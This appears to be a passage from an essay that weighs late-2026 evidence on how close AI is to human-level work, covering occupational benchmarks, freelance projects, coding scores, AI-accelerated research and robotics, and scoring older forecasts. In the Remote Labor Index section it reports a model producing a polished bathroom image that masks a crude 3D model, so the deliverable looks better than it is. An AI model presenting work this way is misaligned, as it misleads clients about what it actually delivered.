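A forecaster who took conventional AI research to mean writing knowledge by hand was wrong about the method. Researchers never managed to write down enough general knowledge to make speech recognition or open-ended translation work well. Hand-written rules are still used in tools and in parts of driving software, but they did not produce the systems that can do many tasks.

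By Hanson's definition, the forecast has so far been right about which methods would bring progress. By the 1990s, statistical translation and hidden Markov models had shown that examples and computing could replace much expert knowledge, which gave forecasters a sound reason to expect further progress. Hanson included statistics in his definition but still expected the work to take centuries. He based that estimate on a period before these methods had enough computing and data.

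If conventional AI covers every approach except copying the brain or simulating evolution, the forecast was right for the wrong reason. That definition includes expert systems, language models and even Eliasmith's neuromorphic machines, so the forecast could succeed whichever worked. Many of its supporters saw a series of separate products and inferred that engineers would automate one skill after another until few were left. Some of those products, like the rule-based translator, used methods that later systems abandoned. The broad range of skills came instead from training one network to predict text, which none of the forecasters had proposed.

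## How close to human level is AI in late 2026?

General models now do enough paid work for a rough comparison with Nilsson's employment test, which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nobody has run the full test, which would mean trying machines in hundreds of occupations, from proofreader to roofer's helper, and asking employers whether the work was good enough. Two benchmarks come closest, because they use tasks from real occupations and compare the machine's work with a professional's.

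### Office tasks

OpenAI's GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations in sectors such as finance, healthcare, manufacturing and government. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average and produces something like a report, a spreadsheet or a presentation. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one from the model and one from a human professional, giving the model a win, a tie or a loss.

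In an updated set of results, the best model won or tied about 74 per cent of the comparisons. Counting ties makes this look better than it is. If two equally good professionals competed and the judges called a fifth of the comparisons a tie, each would win 40 per cent, and so win or tie 60 per cent. But 74 per cent is still a strong result on work that people are paid well to do.

The benchmark covers only the files that people in these occupations produce, and the occupations include social workers, concierges and supervisors of police, so the 74 per cent figure doesn't mean that a model can hold 74 per cent of the jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) review GDPval and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores wouldn't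 show that a machine can do a whole digital job. An employee often has to find out what the task is before starting it.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses larger pieces of work. The Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that warns of risks from AI, built it with the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, sound effects and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours.

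In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three reviewers compare the machine's files with the freelancer's. The machine succeeds if a majority think its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. This is close to GDPval's standard of a win or a tie, but RLI's first scores were very low.

| Date | Best system | Projects done acceptably |
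|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure, 99 projects out of 240, comes from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. With so few projects, chance could move the score by about six percentage points either way, but the rise was much larger. Only one model scored that high, however, and the next best, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed about 21 per cent each. Progress was also uneven, since Fable 5.1 had scored only two points higher than Fable 5.

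Some of the rise came from giving the models more help. At the launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. By July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Each model had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours to work. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. These conditions are reasonable for testing what a model can do, but the scores from 2025 and 2026 don't measure the models alone.

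The work also isn't necessarily cheap. The median project had paid its freelancer $200. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 limit on every project, each acceptable one would have cost about $950 (150 / 0.158), because the client would also be paying for the failures. At an acceptance rate of 41.3 per cent, each would have cost about $360.

A client must also find out which projects have failed. For one architectural job, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work. The evaluators tried to automate this checking with a judge tuned to agree with people on earlier models. It accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 per cent. The judge still ranked the models fairly well, but its acceptance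 rate was not a reliable measure of how good they were.

### From projects to jobs

When it announced the November result, the Center for AI Safety said that the score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Past scores match the first claim. But Welingelichte Kringen points out that the doubling has to stop, because a percentage can't go above 100. Only one more doubling is possible, which would bring the score to 83 per cent.

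A more sensible extrapolation uses the odds of success, which have no upper limit. They rose from 0.026 in October 2025 to 0.70 in November 2026, doubling about every 2.6 months. If that continued, the best model would complete 90 per cent of the projects by about September 2027 and 99 per cent by the middle of 2028. But this trend comes from a single year, and the history of speech recognition shows that such trends can be badly wrong in either direction. The remaining projects may also be harder. Models did best at sound, images, reports and finding data, and worst when many files had to be consistent with one another, as with a 3D house that must look right from every side.

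The benchmark covers only part of remote work, so even a score of 99 per cent wouldn't mean that machines could do 99 per cent of it. It includes 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and leaves out anything that requires talking to the client, physical labour or months of waiting for results. This excludes customer service and tutoring, both of which people do remotely.

The share of projects a machine can do also doesn't determine the share of jobs it can do. A machine that does 41 per cent of projects acceptably might be able to replace 41 per cent of freelancers completely and the rest not at all, in which case it would score 41 per cent on Nilsson's test. Or it might do 41 per cent of every freelancer's projects and replace nobody, in which case it would score zero. The successes cluster in a few kinds of work, so the true score is probably somewhere in between, but the published figure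 doesn't show where.

### Does longer work mean harder work?

A popular alternative is the time horizon, which METR developed. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, have a model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50 per cent. If a model completes 90 per cent of ten-minute tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of two-day tasks, its horizon is four hours.

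The measure stops working when a model completes more than half of even the longest tasks, because the curve then never falls to 50 per cent within the data. The researchers have to guess how the curve continues, and a small change in its slope can change the estimate by days.

It also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for machines. This holds fairly well for programming, but the Center for AI Safety found that it fails on freelance projects in general. The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The models failed at transcribing a piece of music and testing a fast-moving game, which a professional can do quickly, but finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours. So a two-day horizon on software tasks doesn't mean a model can be left to work alone for two days in any job.

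### Software, puzzles and proofs

Programming is the occupation on Nilsson's list with the best evidence. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports how Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, did on FrontierCode 2.0. This test measures how often a model's change to a real open-source program is good enough for the project to adopt.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
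|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real programs) | 49.1% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (business procedures) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |

The order of the models is less informative than their general level, because Anthropic chose these tests for its own launch and, on FrontierCode, compared Fable at a high-effort setting with Google's Carbon at a medium one. On two of the three tests, the best models fail about half the time. Letting Fable work longer didn't always help. On FrontierCode, it scored lower at its maximum setting, where an average task cost $44.70, than at the setting below.

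The best single achievements are much more impressive than these averages. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing it out so that a computer can check every step. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable to design an operating system from scratch. Fable coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself and other agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop.

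Very few people could do any of these things, and doing them would be overwhelming evidence of a person's general ability. Yet the same model fails most of the freelance projects, even though ordinary designers finished many of them in a day or two. Moravec's paradox predicts something like this, although he expected the gap to be mainly between reasoning and movement, and it now also exists within desk work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi quotes Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, calling Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". The phrase fits, but under Nilsson's test, excelling at one part of a job doesn't make up for failing at another.

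Astra's high scores on the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 have the same limitation. They are good evidence that a model can work out new rules, but the games are short. A player can also tell when a level is finished, whereas a freelancer has to judge whether a client will like the result.

### Activity and output

Benchmarks measure what a machine can do on a prepared task. If machines were already acceptable substitutes for many workers, there should be some sign of it in what people buy and produce.

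Freelance markets are a useful test because clients can switch to AI quickly. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports their finding that demand fell by about 7 per cent in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one. Perhaps clients care less about a freelancer's skill when AI can do passable work.

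A fall of 7 per cent is modest, and it doesn't show that AI did 7 per cent of the work. The data also end in March 2026, before the recent jump, when the best agent could complete only about 4 per cent of the RLI projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand has shifted between kinds of work and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit from that finding, but it is compatible with the university study, since clients can drop some tasks and commission others.

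People's impressions are a poor substitute for such measurements. METR polled and interviewed Anthropic's staff during the 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But over the previous year, the test scores of Anthropic's models had improved only about 1.9 times as fast as before.

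Both numbers could be right. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the other half, the work as a whole goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.8 times as fast. The other half might consist of waiting for training runs to finish or deciding what to try next. The staff may also have overestimated the gain, or produced a lot of code and experiments that made little difference. So when workers report a twelvefold gain, neither their company nor a forecaster should expect twelve times the output.

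### How firm is the speed-up?

The figure of 1.9 matters for forecasts because it is the first outside estimate of how much AI is speeding up its own development. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the estimate's weaknesses. Different ways of analysing the test scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to help from AI.

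The researchers also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop development from accelerating further over the next year. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the published version had several plausible interpretations.

Still, an estimate near 2 would have surprised well-informed people at the start of the year. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Most of METR's range is above his forecast.

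### Physical work

Many of the jobs on Nilsson's list require manual work. Dishwashers, roofers' helpers and home health aides work in places that vary from day to day, and they handle objects that bend, slip and break.

General-purpose models have begun to control robots. On RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model operates a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, according to Hindustan Times. Astra scored 29.8 and Fable 5.1 scored 27.6. Fable 5.2 also beat most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots. An Anthropic video, described by thezvi, shows Fable 5.2 controlling real robots as they solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture. Anthropic says it never explicitly trained the model for some of these tasks.

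If that last claim holds up, it matters more than the score, because the forecast depends on how much engineering each new occupation needs. A text-trained model that can operate a robot arm without special preparation would suggest that this amount is shrinking. But a simulator leaves out most of what makes manual work hard, such as worn tools, wet surfaces and a patient who moves at the wrong moment. A video doesn't show how many attempts failed, and Anthropic reported both results itself. Neither result comes from a test in an unfamiliar home, which Wozniak's coffee test requires.

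Driverless taxis are better evidence, because they carry paying passengers on public roads every day. But it took 25 years to get from an impressive demonstration, by Navlab 5 in 1995, to a taxi service, and the taxis still rely on remote staff. If household robots are now roughly where Navlab 5 was then, a similar wait would bring them into service in the 2050s. The wait could be shorter, since general models give robots knowledge of the world that Navlab lacked.

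A rough scoring of the jobs in the Foresight Institute's sample looks like this:

| Job | Closest evidence | Can machines do the whole job acceptably? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreader | Document tasks such as GDPval's | Probably most of it |
| Computer programmer | About half of changes good enough to adopt | Not without a person directing and checking |
| Paralegal | Document tasks such as GDPval's | Much of the paperwork; little evidence on the rest |
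| Marriage and family counsellor | RLI leaves out work with clients | Unknown |
| Dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide | Simulated robot arms and short videos | No |

The judgements in the last column are debatable, but even a more generous reader would struggle to credit AI with half of the list. In Epoch AI's November 2026 trial, none of six leading models met the organisation's standard for its own employees, which suggests that AI also falls short of human level at desk work.

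### Why current forecasts differ by decades

People who look at this evidence give very different dates. thezvi writes that the present speed-up is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from 2025, and that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away by naive extrapolation. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave even-odds dates in the 2040s or the 2090s, depending on how the question was worded.

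Much of the disagreement comes from predicting different things. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs its successor without human help. This is mainly desk work, with quick feedback and an unlimited supply of computer-readable results, so it could arrive before machines can clean a kitchen. OpenAI's date is a company's target for one occupation. METR found that people still control the process at Anthropic. The survey's questions, by contrast, cover every human task or job, including surgery and roofing.

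The forecasts also differ on whether automated research will speed up everything else. If the remaining work would take 20 years at the 2024 pace, it would take 10 at a steady twice that pace. It would take less than three and a half if the pace instead doubled every year, from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16 times the 2024 pace. The assumption about acceleration can therefore move a forecast from the 2040s to 2030, and METR's evidence, which covers a single year at one company, isn't enough to show which assumption is right. Robots may gain less than software because somebody has to build and test them in real time.

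Developers might also choose to slow down. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown after several hacking incidents involving AI agents. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. The original argument did not account for this possibility, since it assumed that successful companies would always want to build the next system as soon as they could pay for it.

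### The original dates

Some of the forecasts made between 1998 and 2016 have now fallen due, and others soon will.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Robots that dust and take out the rubbish by 2010 | Failed |
| Moravec | The brain's computing power for about $1,000 in the 2020s | Nearly met for speed, far from met for memory |
| Legg | A "proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language by about 2020 | Late; movement is still the weak part |
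| Shakirov | Human-level AI reasonably likely by 2021–2026 | Failing |
| Legg | Roughly human-level AI, with a mean date of 2028 | Open for desk work, unlikely for all work |
| Kurzweil | A machine that passes the Turing test by 2029 | Open; depends on the judges and the length of the test |
| Moravec | A freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040 | Open |

Kurzweil's date looks much more likely to be right than it did ten years ago, partly because he chose a test of conversation, which is what language models do best. A machine could pass the test in 2029 and still be unable to do most of the jobs on Nilsson's list.

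Legg's forecast of 2028 is harder to judge because he called "human level" a vague term. If it means the mental work that people do at a desk, the RLI trend makes 2028 possible, but only if the remaining projects are no harder than the ones already done and the trend extends to work with clients, which nobody has tested in the same way. If it includes manual work, robots would have to go from short demonstrations to reliable service in about two years, a step that took self-driving cars 25. Missing 2028 wouldn't make his forecast wrong, because his 90 per cent range ran to 2036.
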